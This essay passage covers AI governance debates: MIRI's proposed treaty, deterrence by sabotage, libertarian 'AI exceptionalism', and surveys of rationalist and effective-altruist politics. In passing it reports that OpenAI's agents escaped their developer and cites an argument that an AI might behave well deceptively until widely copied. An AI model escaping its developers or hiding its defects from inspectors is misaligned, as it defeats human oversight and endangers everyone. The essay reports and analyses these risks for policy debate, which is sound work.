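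The calculation probably exaggerates the jump. Much of the growth comes from companies spending more, and they would buy fewer chips if they couldn't legally use them. Governments could also raise a cap gradually instead of removing it all at once. A different form of the objection is stronger against MIRI's agreement, which would keep existing chips in supervised buildings. A government that seized the chips in its territory might build a dangerous AI before others could respond. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which might force a cheating country to spend a decade rebuilding its industry, but they decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI.

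Belrose also expected a pause to move research to countries with fewer rules. MIRI agrees and cites this as a reason for a wider ban. Its researchers estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. The objection is therefore strong against the 2023 letter and national moratoria, but weaker against a treaty that nearly every country has joined. It is uncertain whether governments can get such a treaty. If an attempt failed and only the careful developers stopped, the result would be the one Yudkowsky predicted in 2001.

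Belrose also argued that safety researchers learn by working with capable systems, so a pause would leave them with theory. Amodei made the same point about 2023 in his remark about bacteria. The argument is somewhat weaker now that models have improved and researchers have far more to study. MIRI's drafters add that waiting for the most informative moment would be risky, because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous AI. Once one exists, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would require much more intrusive supervision.

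Some researchers hope for a short pause in which AI itself works out how to make its successors safe. Scher and colleagues object that an AI weak enough to trust may not be able to solve the problem quickly, while one strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. This is a reason for doubt more than a refutation, since there could be a level of ability between the two. They raise a similar doubt about More's old advice to develop defenses faster. Some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, may always be easier to carry out than to defend against, and an AI might invent new ones.

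Matthew Barnett warned in the same debate that an indefinite worldwide pause would need a very powerful global authority to sustain it. Jeffrey Heninger replied in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that heavy regulation has stopped progress in particular industries while the rest of society carried on normally. The precedents show that people can suppress a technology for decades without a police state. They are weaker evidence that people can suppress it everywhere, because it has seldom mattered much if one country kept a little of the forbidden industry.

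MIRI replies that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company succeeded in controlling a superintelligence, Scher and colleagues write, perhaps one to ten people would hold more power than anyone in history. But MIRI expects a company that builds superintelligence with current methods to lose control of it, in which case nobody would become dictator. The reply is therefore most persuasive to people who are more optimistic about alignment than MIRI. Bryan Caplan sees rival countries as a safeguard against tyranny. The agreement would partly preserve that safeguard, because the United States and China would remain separate and suspicious of each other. Smaller countries would have less protection if the two agreed.

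### Deterrence instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed restraining governments with threats. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that if one country seemed about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing its datacenters. Each government would expect this and hold back. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They also wanted governments to keep AI chips from terrorists and to compete in making their own.

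This plan needs no world authority or general ban on research, so it leaves private developers freer than MIRI's would. Its weakness is that a government has to act before its rival succeeds, whereas in the Cold War a country could retaliate after an attack it could see. The government must therefore know how close its rival is. If the crucial advance is a better algorithm, spies may notice too late, or a nervous government may bomb a datacenter that posed no threat.

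MIRI accepts that without a treaty, governments might attack each other's projects, and it offers its inspections as a way to avoid this. Its deeper objection is that deterrence prevents one country from getting far ahead, but several could still advance together at the same speed. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, deterrence only changes who builds it.

### Companies and governments at the end of 2026

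By the end of the year, the leading American companies favored slowing down but opposed stopping. Altman agreed with Amodei that developers should control the pace of frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the idea too, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse by customers, but would not address the risk of an AI escaping from its developer, as OpenAI's agents had.

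Other safety advocates found Amodei's position too complacent. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic tries to set an example of safety while also racing to build superintelligence, and that other companies follow it in both. He argued that this is a bad trade-off if even the best company's precautions are badly inadequate.

Governments had agreed to talk about AI without agreeing to limit it. In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should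 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should take part in any major military decision that involves AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In a vaguer account from the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a limit on training.

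Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead, and the US government further restricted China's access to AI chips that week. Chinese officials have reason to suspect that a slowdown would preserve this lead. Amodei wants to keep the chip restrictions while the two countries negotiate. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, as quoted in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

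MIRI had imagined that the two countries would approach a treaty in stages. They would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then open secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs, and finally negotiate limits. The new warning channel resembles part of the second stage. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommended that the United States also use the dialogue to prepare verification methods, without which neither side could trust a limit.

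A crisis might leave no time to proceed in stages. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that an American president will have to make the important decisions in an emergency, without years to build a bureaucracy that understands AI. Scher and colleagues give this possibility as a reason to have a draft ready. A president who adopted it in a hurry would have little time to consider which of its powers might later be hard to remove.

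## Why regulate AI and little else

Many people who want governments to control AI strictly also want them to regulate most other things less. They complain that officials delay useful medicines, forbid new housing and make nuclear power needlessly expensive. Someone who holds this combination of views, known as AI exceptionalism, can keep most of Max More's objections to regulators while making one large exception for AI.

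### Who makes the exception

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has argued at length both for regulating AI and for regulating little else. American hospitals and universities have boards that must approve research on human subjects. Alexander concluded that these boards save a handful of people a year and, by delaying better treatments, kill between 10,000 and 100,000. Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?* quotes his verdict: "If this were a medication, I would not prescribe it."

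Alexander has a similar complaint about nuclear power. In *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference* (2024), his account of a meeting of advocates for faster technological and economic progress, he explained how safety rules keep reactors expensive. Regulators require plants to keep radiation as low as they reasonably can. If a company invents a reactor that is twice as safe and costs half as much, regulators can tell it to spend the savings on more safety until the new reactor costs as much as the old one. Power companies then keep burning coal, which is much more dangerous. He suggested a fixed standard instead, perhaps a thousand times safer than coal, so that inventors who met it could concentrate on cutting costs.

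Yet in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander defended Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Chip factories, their customers and data centers would have to register with the government and admit inspectors. The chips would eventually carry software that let either country stop them. After 2030, companies could not train new models with open weights, which anyone can download and alter.

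The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants more housing, cheaper energy and fewer obstacles to science. In 2023 he wrote that if a single dial controlled all progress, he would turn it up as far as he practically could, despite a real risk that AI would kill everyone. He would much prefer separate dials, so that people could build freely in most fields and hold back in a few. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (2026), he considered a White House plan to make developers ask permission before releasing highly capable models. He thought the plan "could be the right thing" if officials implemented it well, though he complained that they had avoided preparing for it.

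The economist Samuel Hammond wrote in *Ninety-five theses on AI* that a person can be an "accelerationist" about housing, transportation and healthcare and still worry about AI. Yudkowsky also combines these views. His essay calling for a treaty on AI gives rents that soar because construction is illegal as an example of what bad laws do. These writers all kept their general enthusiasm for technology while supporting controls on AI. Only surveys could show how many other safety advocates hold both views.

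### The argument for an exception

The case for treating AI differently has five premises.

1. A superintelligence could kill people who never agreed to the risk.
2. It could kill them anywhere, so nobody could escape by moving to a country with better laws.
3. Nobody could undo the harm or compensate the victims.
4. Developers might not get to learn from their first serious failure, because it might kill them too.
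5. Markets and courts punish a developer only after the harm has happened.

Exceptionalists conclude that the ordinary libertarian reasons for leaving a technology alone do not apply to superintelligence.

Each premise removes a safeguard that libertarians usually rely on. A patient who takes an experimental drug chooses the risk. People can leave a badly governed city, and a polluter can compensate the neighbors. Engineers learn from plane crashes to build safer planes, and an airline with too many crashes loses customers. More's case for free experiment assumed that most of these safeguards would work.

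The fifth premise is a little too strong, because investors and insurers do try to anticipate harm, and some people want to require developers to insure against catastrophe. But a company has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one that would also kill everyone. The conclusion removes a presumption against regulation but doesn't show that any particular regulation would work.

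Alexander has illustrated the exception with a casino game. A slightly psychic gambler wins a double-or-nothing bet 75% of the time. If she stakes all her money every time, her average wealth grows by half with each bet, but this average comes from the rare cases in which she never loses. The chance that she has nothing left after five bets is

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76, or 76%.

If she stakes half her money each time, she always has something left. Over a long run, her wealth grows by about 14% per bet, faster than if she staked any other fixed share. Alexander thinks most new technologies are favorable bets that society should take, even though it will sometimes lose, as it did with thalidomide and leaded gasoline. Developing a technology that could destroy the world is different because it means staking everything. If people developed ten such technologies, each with an even chance of disaster,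 they would have one chance in 1,024 of surviving them all.

The comparison explains why someone might welcome nearly every invention and still refuse one, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do next. The gambler can protect herself by betting less, whereas people facing a superintelligence that might kill everyone cannot choose to risk only half of humanity. They can improve the odds before building it or decline to build it, and Alexander does not want them to decline forever.

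### Yudkowsky's three levels

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky proposed a rule for deciding who should regulate a product. He would normally let willing customers accept risks to themselves. If a product might kill someone standing near the customer, cities or countries should decide, since they can try different laws and people can choose where to live. If a product kills people on the other side of the planet, governments should negotiate a treaty. Yudkowsky put superintelligence in this last category.

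Cigarettes fit the rule well. Smokers bear most of the danger and consent to it, although many start as teenagers and then become addicted. Yudkowsky's own example of the second level is smoke that drifts across a room. One city can ban smoking in bars while another lets bar owners decide.

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus to learn what would make it more contagious or deadly. An infected technician could start a pandemic, so even a small laboratory belongs at the third level. Alexander and Mowshowitz also make an exception for this research. "AI exceptionalism" is a slightly misleading name for their view, since they would restrain other technologies that might kill people everywhere.

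Nuclear power is harder to classify. A reactor mainly endangers its neighbors, but fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident drifted across much of Europe, reaching people who had no vote in the Soviet Union. If a country builds a coal plant instead of a reactor, the plant adds carbon dioxide to everyone's atmosphere. By Yudkowsky's rule, coal needs international attention at least as much as nuclear power does, which supports Alexander's complaint that regulators have worried more about nuclear power, the less dangerous of the two.

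Climate change clearly belongs at the third level. Someone who accepts the rule for AI should therefore accept that governments may negotiate over fossil fuels, though many libertarians would rather they didn't. The rule does not imply that the two treaties should be equally strict. Yudkowsky pointed out that blocking a single coal plant leaves the world slightly cooler, whereas stopping a single AI company hardly helps if the others continue. Warming also does its damage over decades, so governments can measure it and tax the people who cause it. A product's harm to distant people can justify a treaty, but a ban also requires that nobody could repair the harm or learn from it.

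An open-weight chatbot can fall at any of the three levels. If it gives an adult user bad advice about his diet, the matter is between him and the developer. A swindler can use the same chatbot to rob someone on another continent, though he could also do this by telephone. Yudkowsky's rule does not specify how responsible a developer is for what customers do, or how likely a death must be before it counts. If any remote chance of death counted, ordinary computers would need a treaty too. A future chatbot that could teach almost anyone to start a pandemic would be a much better candidate for one, especially because its developer could not recall the copies. Hammond thinks it is pointless to restrict abilities that are already widespread or cheap to reproduce, but he adds that "releasing an exotic animal into the wild is a felony."

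### How much risk people may impose on others

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defense of the minimal state, the philosopher Robert Nozick considered when people may forbid a risky activity. He saw rights as boundaries that others may not cross without consent. But anyone who drives a car might kill a stranger, and if every such risk violated a right, people could do almost nothing. If only actual harm violated rights, though, a man could play Russian roulette on a stranger without violating any right, as long as the gun didn't fire.

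Nozick considered permitting risky acts as long as people pay for any harm they cause, but he saw several difficulties. Nobody can compensate a dead victim, and the person responsible may not have enough money. Some acts also frighten everyone, including people who never become victims and so would receive no payment. He thought this general fear could justify a ban. All these difficulties apply to a superintelligence that might kill everyone.

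Nozick also thought that the people a ban protects could owe compensation to those it restricts. Suppose they forbid someone with epilepsy to drive. He might never have had an accident, and he loses something that most people depend on. In Nozick's view, those made safer by the ban must compensate him for that disadvantage, for instance by helping to pay for taxis. They would owe nothing to a man forbidden to play Russian roulette with unwilling strangers, or to a manufacturer forbidden to use an unusually dangerous process, because few people need to do these things to live normally.

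Training a superintelligence resembles the dangerous manufacturing process, so a libertarian who follows Nozick can forbid it without compensating the companies if the risk is large enough. Restrictions on ordinary computers would be more like the ban on driving. Plan A leaves today's laptops and phones alone, but Alexander says that if their production approached twice the current level, governments might have to tax or cap it until manufacturers redesigned the chips so that they could not train AI. By Nozick's reasoning, governments would then owe compensation to people who could no longer afford a computer.

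Nozick did not set the probability at which a risk violates someone's rights. The answer may depend on whether one considers the risk to each person or the total number of deaths. Suppose that a training run has one chance in a million of killing all eight billion people alive. Each person's risk is then about the same as an average American's risk of dying in a road accident over three days. But the expected number of deaths is

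8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000.

A libertarian who looks only at the risk to each individual might permit the run. Someone who adds up the deaths would demand a very good reason for it, and would object more strongly if she also counted the future generations who would never live. If the chance of disaster were 10%, both would forbid the run.

### Why critics reject the exception

Opponents of many earlier technologies also believed theirs was a special case. The Cato Institute's *Why AI overregulation could kill world’s next tech revolution* points out that promising technologies nearly always provoke fears, often of doomsday, and holds that the benefits have dwarfed the harms every time. *The Enemies of Progress* lists earlier panics over factory machines, nuclear energy and genetically modified crops. Nuclear energy is the most troubling precedent for people who see AI as an exception.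 Its opponents thought they were preventing a catastrophe, but nuclear advocates at Alexander's conference blamed them for millions of deaths from coal pollution.

This history is a good reason to distrust general alarm, but it cannot refute a specific argument about how AI differs from reactors and crops. Defective reactors don't try to fool inspectors, but Alexander argues that a defective AI might deliberately behave well until people had made millions of copies of it.

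A statistical version of the objection, made in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, is that forecasters should start from how often an event has happened before, and human extinction has never happened. But nobody would be left to record an extinction, so people could never have observed one. Nobody has built a superintelligence either, so there are no safe trials of one from which to calculate a rate.

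Other critics expect regulators to fail at AI for the same reasons they fail elsewhere. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, warns of a ratchet in which governments adopt a few sensible rules and create an apparatus to enforce them, which then expands, as it did in finance after the 2008 crash and in aviation after the 2001 attacks. Rules can also target the wrong thing. In 1973 the United States banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise, and the ban kept applying even to designs that made hardly any. A cap on compute likewise forbids large models that are harmless.

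A more precise rule may not be possible. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, a computing specialist who advised the American government on chip export controls says he spent months looking for a way to block only the excessively risky uses of chips without invading users' privacy. He concluded that there probably wasn't one, though he still thought some controls might be justified.

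Exceptionalists can reply that slowness, the usual fault of regulators, may be useful for AI. Patients die waiting when an agency is slow to approve a good drug, but a delay in approving a superintelligence gives researchers time to make it safe. This reply works only if regulation delays the dangerous research. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* predicts that regulation will send it abroad instead.

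Nor does the reply cover a government that misuses its powers. Suppose that without regulation there is a 20% chance that humans keep control of a superintelligence and remain free. Regulation doubles the chance that they keep control, to 40%, but in 60% of those cases the government uses the AI to establish a dictatorship. The chance of a good outcome is then

0.40 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.16, or 16%.

In this example, regulation makes both extinction and freedom less likely. It would break even at a 50% chance of dictatorship. A libertarian who expects extinction without regulation can accept regulation by a very untrustworthy government, while one who is more hopeful about AI cannot.

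Alexander thinks critics exaggerate the harm that chip controls would do. He compares Plan A to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections, yet a month's supply costs about $14 and the rules have not led to dictatorship. He admits that doctors waste time on forms and that patients sometimes go without their medicine. He expects Plan A to raise the price of AI chips by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. By his rough estimate, chipmaking would go from being about as regulated as the average American industry to being among the most heavily regulated 5%.

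Alexander is less confident about how governments would carry out the rest. Plan A would make companies publish their research methods, so that no single company or country could dominate once open weights were banned. He concedes that a government might ban open weights but drop the publishing requirement. His critics predict this kind of selective expansion of power.

The exception also depends on disputed probabilities. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel tells policymakers to avoid "Pascal's mugging", in which someone wins a concession by describing an enormous harm with only a tiny chance of happening. The warning is fair for a risk of one in a billion, but most exceptionalists consider the danger from AI about as likely as risks that people ordinarily insure against, or much more likely. Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It’s a Constructive Dialogue* reports that enthusiasts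 for progress often refuse to name a probability because they think there are too many unknowns. But a person who cannot estimate a danger has no grounds for calling it negligible.

Even people who expect superintelligence soon may not want to regulate it yet. The policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks as a classical liberal, opposes "literally almost all AI regulation" in *Before Leviathan Wakes*. He also told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that general superintelligence has an 80–90% chance of arriving within twenty years. He doubts that it would immediately be all-powerful, and he worries that premature rules would be hard to change and might cause the outcomes they are meant to prevent. He opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but supports its successor, SB 53.

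Ball's advice is sensible if the problem will become clear before it becomes fatal, but the fourth premise denies that it will. In practice, he and Alexander may be closer than their principles suggest. Alexander does not expect any government to adopt Plan A before 2028 or 2029, when he thinks the danger will be too obvious to miss. He also admits some sympathy for the enthusiasts he met in 2024, most of whom were worried about AI but kept supporting it out of loyalty to progress.

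### Dynamism and stasis

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. She accepts that advanced AI is dangerous but thinks parts of the safety movement are too fond of control. In *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) borrows the terms "dynamism" and "stasis" from *The Future and Its Enemies*, a 1998 book by Virginia Postrel, then the editor of the libertarian magazine Reason. Postrel contrasted dynamism, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", with stasis, a regulated world that values stability and control. Stasists do not necessarily oppose economic growth. *Progress and Its Enemies* explains that they want change to be predictable, so they prefer to leave decisions about it to experts.

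Toner thinks critics are wrong to call safety advocates enemies of technology or of risk. The advocates she knows adopt new gadgets early and like investments with a small chance of a huge return. But she considers some of their policies stasist. Her plainest example is Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which discusses worldwide surveillance. She calls it probably her least favorite paper on existential risk. She also criticizes the assumption that the world would be safer with fewer leading AI projects, and the 2023 campaign to require developers to get licenses before training the most advanced models. She helped organize two workshops on licensing that August and concluded that it was not feasible, at least then.

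Toner argues that superhuman AI itself threatens dynamism. If machines killed or displaced everyone, she would not call the result dynamic, however inventive the machines were, because people would have no part in it. But she would also consider it a failure if a few people prevented this by taking control of everything. She does not claim to have a complete solution. Postrel thought good rules let people act on their own knowledge, apply to simple units that people can combine freely, support lasting commitments, protect criticism and competition, and leave room for smaller, competing sets of rules. Toner thinks transparency, whistleblower protections and independent audits fit this description. She also values open models, though she wants some precautions before developers release the most advanced ones.

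MIRI's proposed agreement fits it badly. The cap on training is a simple rule that applies to everyone, but officials would also have to approve many smaller training runs, and scientists could not pursue certain ideas. MIRI can answer, as Toner expects, that people need to survive before they can experiment. She writes that if Bostrom's black balls exist, humanity is probably lost anyway. She suspects that many inventions are dark gray instead of black, so that the danger depends partly on how society handles them. She also thinks advocates of control pay too little attention to the harm they would do if no black ball exists. This will not persuade someone who believes that superintelligence is a black ball and that a treaty could keep anyone from drawing it. It is a better argument against extending the same controls to AIs that are dangerous in more ordinary ways.

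## What surveys show about the politics of rationalists and effective altruists

Many people who worry about advanced AI are effective altruists, rationalists or both. Rationalists gather around LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better. Both communities have surveyed their members for years, and the results give a rough test of whether libertarians changed their minds or other people came to outnumber them. The libertarian share on LessWrong fell mostly before 2015, years before MIRI asked governments for a halt. Newcomers probably account for much of the decline.

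### The falling share of libertarians

Scott Alexander ran the first LessWrong survey in 2009. He received 166 responses but could use only 138 of the political answers, partly because some people sent manifestos. According to *Survey Results*, libertarians were the largest group, with 62 of the 138, followed by liberals with 53.

Later surveys asked people to choose from a list of labels. The 2023 question was "Which of these labels do you most identify with?" In the table, "left of center" combines liberals, social democrats, socialists, communists and Greens. The percentages exclude people who skipped the question, so some differ slightly from the published percentages.

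| Year | People who chose a label | Libertarian | Left of center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 138 | 45% | 51% |
| 2011 | 1,053 | 33% | 64% |
| 2012 | 1,155 | 31% | 66% |
| 2013 | 1,594 | 27% | 69% |
| 2014 | 1,456 | 26% | 69% |
| 2022 | 165 | 34% | 52% |
| 2023 | 493 | 25% | 65% |

The jump in 2022 is probably not a libertarian revival. In *2022 Survey Results*, the organizer says he mistakenly let people write in their own answers, and he later suspected that this had distorted the choice among the listed labels. The sample was also small, at 165 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and one the size of the 2009 sample would have a margin of about eight. The real uncertainty is larger because the respondents were volunteers.

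The larger surveys are a better guide. The share of LessWrong readers who called themselves libertarians fell from a third in 2011 to about a quarter in 2014. It was still about a quarter in the 2023 survey, months after Yudkowsky called in TIME for a worldwide shutdown.

### Newcomers and veterans

The libertarian share of survey respondents fell between 2009 and 2011, but not necessarily because anyone gave up libertarianism. The number of libertarians who responded rose from 62 to 352, while the number of liberals rose faster, from 53 to 376, as did the number of socialists, from 17 to 290.

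A commenter on *2011 Survey Results* analyzed 822 of the responses and found that longer-standing members of the community were more likely to be libertarians. Reading more of Yudkowsky's essays or earning more points from other users made no significant difference. The commenter suggested that these members had come from Overcoming Bias, the "relatively libertarian" blog where Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson wrote before LessWrong existed. LessWrong had probably also attracted more people from outside the United States, who were more likely to be socialists.

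The libertarian share of respondents fell by five points between 2012 and 2014. The growth in foreign readers does not explain this decline, because Americans made up 55% of respondents in both years, according to *2012 Survey Results* and *2014 Survey Results*.

A rough calculation shows how much the veterans mattered. In 2011, 27.7% of respondents had been around since Overcoming Bias. Suppose that 45% of them were libertarians, as in the 2009 survey. To produce the overall figure of 33%, about 29% of the newer members must have been libertarians:

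0.277 × 45% + 0.723 × 29% ≈ 33%.

By 2014 the veterans were only 14% of respondents. If neither group's politics had changed, the overall share would have been

0.14 × 45% + 0.86 × 29% ≈ 31%.

The actual figure was 26%, so the shrinking proportion of veterans explains about two points of the seven-point fall. The other five could have come from still newer, less libertarian members, from libertarians who left or skipped the survey, or from people who changed their minds. Veterans could hardly have produced the whole effect by changing their minds, since their libertarian share would have had to drop from 45% to about 8% in three years.

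Other answers confirm that the membership changed a great deal. The next table includes people who found LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky published online to teach his ideas about reasoning.

| Year | Arrived through Overcoming Bias | Arrived through the Harry Potter novel | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 27.7% | 18.0% | 27.2 |
| 2012 | 22.4% | 22.1% | 27.8 |
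| 2014 | 14.0% | 25.6% | 27.7 |
| 2023 | 7.8% | 28.5% | 30.5 |

Respondents' mean age rose by only about three years between 2011 and 2023, which suggests that the two surveys did not reach the same group of people. Of the 525 people who said in 2023 when they had discovered the community, 290 had done so within the previous five years. The share of respondents who worked in or studied AI rose from about 3% in 2014 to 16% in 2023.

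About 75% of the 2012 respondents who had published on the site's main page had taken the previous year's survey, compared with about 25% of those who only read the site. A fairly stable group of writers could therefore have changed its mind about government while readers came and went. The writers' shift would barely have changed the survey averages, because Yudkowsky's answers count no more than a new reader's.

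The surveys also began too late to measure the Extropians. The median respondent in 2009 was 25, which means they were about 12 when More and Goertzel argued over whether the state was a spontaneous order. Few of the libertarian respondents could have learned their politics on the Extropians' mailing list, though they may have picked up some of the list's politics later from Hanson and Yudkowsky.

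### What people meant by "libertarian"

The word "libertarian" means different things to different respondents. In the United States it usually implies support for free markets, but in Europe it has long been associated with socialists who oppose the state. One libertarian socialist explained that he chose "socialist" in 2011 because the examples on the form made clear that "libertarian" had its American meaning, and that he would otherwise have chosen "libertarian". The 2009 survey could therefore have counted some people as libertarians whom the 2011 survey counted as socialists.

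Small changes to the other labels had large effects. In 2014 Alexander replaced "Socialist" with "Social Democratic" and kept the same description. He estimated that liberals amounting to about eight percentage points switched to the new label. That shift could have happened without anyone's politics changing, and it was larger than the decline in libertarians between 2011 and 2014. It had little effect on the libertarian share because the people who switched were choosing between two labels on the left.

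When surveys offered a longer list of political labels, many libertarians chose a more specific one. People who called themselves left-libertarians outnumbered those who chose simply "libertarian" by 102 to 91 in 2012 and by 192 to 164 in 2014. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* counts 245 left-libertarians and 190 libertarians in a table of charitable donations. Left-libertarians generally combine a strong belief in individual freedom with more concern for equality than free-market libertarians have.

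Some respondents in 2012 also took the Political Compass, an online test that scores economic views and attitudes to authority separately, each from −10 to 10. The 476 people who reported a result averaged −2.4 on economics, which is moderately left-wing, and −5 on authority, which is strongly libertarian. The authority score depends heavily on social questions, so someone can score as libertarian and still want high taxes.

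Party registration is another reason not to treat these libertarians as a political bloc. The 2016 survey reached well beyond LessWrong, and many respondents came from Alexander's blog. Of the 923 Americans who answered the question about party registration, 39% were registered as Democrats, 8% as Republicans and only 3% as Libertarians. Nearly half had not registered with any party.

### Effective altruists and Alexander's readers

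Effective altruists are much less likely than LessWrong users to be libertarians. In the effective altruism movement's 2024 survey, 7.3% of respondents chose "libertarian", compared with about a quarter of respondents to the 2023 LessWrong survey. Of the effective altruists surveyed, 70% placed themselves on the left, 11.9% in the center and 4.5% on the right.

The real difference between the two groups may be smaller. Effective altruists could choose either "libertarian" or a position on the left–right scale, so a left-libertarian might have chosen "left". The groups also overlap. In 2023, 28% of LessWrong respondents considered themselves effective altruists and another 35% said "sorta". Still, if the AI safety field came to recruit more from effective altruism than from LessWrong, its libertarian share would fall even if nobody's views changed.

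Effective altruists also do not appear to have been moving further left when the campaign for AI laws began. Fewer respondents in 2024 than in earlier years described themselves as fully on the left, and more chose the center or center-left.

Alexander has separately surveyed the readers of his own blog, first called Slate Star Codex and later Astral Codex Ten. On the form for one *SSC Survey*, he asks readers not to complain about the political descriptions, because they had to match LessWrong's. In 2017 his readers placed themselves on a left-to-right scale, and *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) reports an average of 4.55 out of 10. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5, so the average reader was somewhat left of center.

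The same readers gave mixed answers on economic freedom. On five-point scales, they averaged 3.5 for loosening restrictions on immigration and 4.5 for legal gay marriage, both of which libertarians usually support. They averaged 2.9 for raising the minimum wage, which is close to neutral, though such an average can hide strong disagreement between two groups. Alexander omitted some political questions from the public data for *ACX Survey Results 2024* because honest answers might have got people into trouble.

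### AI and distrust of government

In LessWrong's surveys, respondents chose an engineered pandemic every time as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The share choosing unfriendly AI was 16.5% in 2011, 13.5% in 2012, 16.2% in 2014 and 17.2% in 2016. This share stayed nearly level while the libertarian share fell, so the decline of libertarianism did not by itself make people more worried about AI.

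The 2014 survey allows a more direct comparison because respondents rated their agreement with MIRI's mission and also gave their views on several policies. The average rating was 3.9 out of 5. Agreement with the mission correlated only weakly with support for a basic income (0.107), so views on basic income would explain about 1% of the variation in views of MIRI. The published list, which includes correlations down to about 0.1, has none between agreement with MIRI's mission and opinions about taxes or the minimum wage.

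Left-wingers and libertarians could thus agree about MIRI in 2014, when it was a research institute and supporting it did not commit anyone to a new law. They might have disagreed about a treaty. More's followers and social democrats can both want someone to work out how to build a safe AI, but they disagree about whether to trust a government with the power to stop everyone else.

LessWrong's members remained skeptical of government competence even though most of them were on the left. An optional part of the 2023 survey asked how much they agreed that "The government knows well how to balance costs and benefits." The average answer from 394 people was 2.0 on a five-point scale. They were less negative about financial regulation, giving an average of 2.8 to a statement that government rules make markets work well and fairly.

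Libertarians cannot account for all of this distrust. Suppose that a quarter of the people who answered were libertarians and that every one of them gave the lowest possible score of 1. The others would still have averaged

(2.0 − 0.25 × 1) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2.3,

which is well below the neutral score of 3. Someone can call himself a liberal or a social democrat and share much of More's low opinion of regulators. The answers came only from people willing to complete an extra section on politics, but they suggest that the Extropians' distrust of officials was more widespread than their preferred label.

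Political labels also miss the change that matters most here, which is a change of view on AI alone. A libertarian who became a social democrat would choose a new label, but one who decides that AI is the one technology governments must control may still choose "libertarian" on the next survey. The libertarian share on LessWrong stayed at a quarter between 2014 and 2023, and it could have done so even if every libertarian there had made that exception.

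Following the same people over time would help show whether their views changed. The effective altruists' survey matched some of its 2024 respondents to their 2022 answers. Only nine people who had called themselves center-right and three who had called themselves right-wing answered the political question both times, and most of them kept the same label. Twelve people are too few to support a conclusion about the movement, and two years is a short time to look for a change that took Yudkowsky more than twenty years.

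## From fighting export controls on encryption to supporting them on chips

An export control is a law that forbids the sale of a technology abroad or requires a license for it. In the 1990s many Extropians and their allies fought American export controls on encryption. Since 2022 many people who fear advanced AI have supported export controls on the chips used to train it. The two groups are mostly different people. Hal Finney, who belonged to both the Extropians and the cypherpunks, died in 2014, and Tim May, the cypherpunks' most prolific writer, died in 2018. Yudkowsky, who now wants governments to track every AI chip, was in his early teens when the cypherpunks first met.

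### The fight over encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The American government classed strong encryption as a munition, so anyone who wanted to send an encryption program abroad needed a license. Companies could get permission more easily if they weakened their products. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the United States but only 40-bit keys in the international version.

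A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, and a determined attacker could try them all. In 1995 Finney posted a message encrypted by the export version and challenged others to read it. Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, did so in about eight days with the computers at his workplace. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the same machines would have needed about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long to try every 128-bit key.

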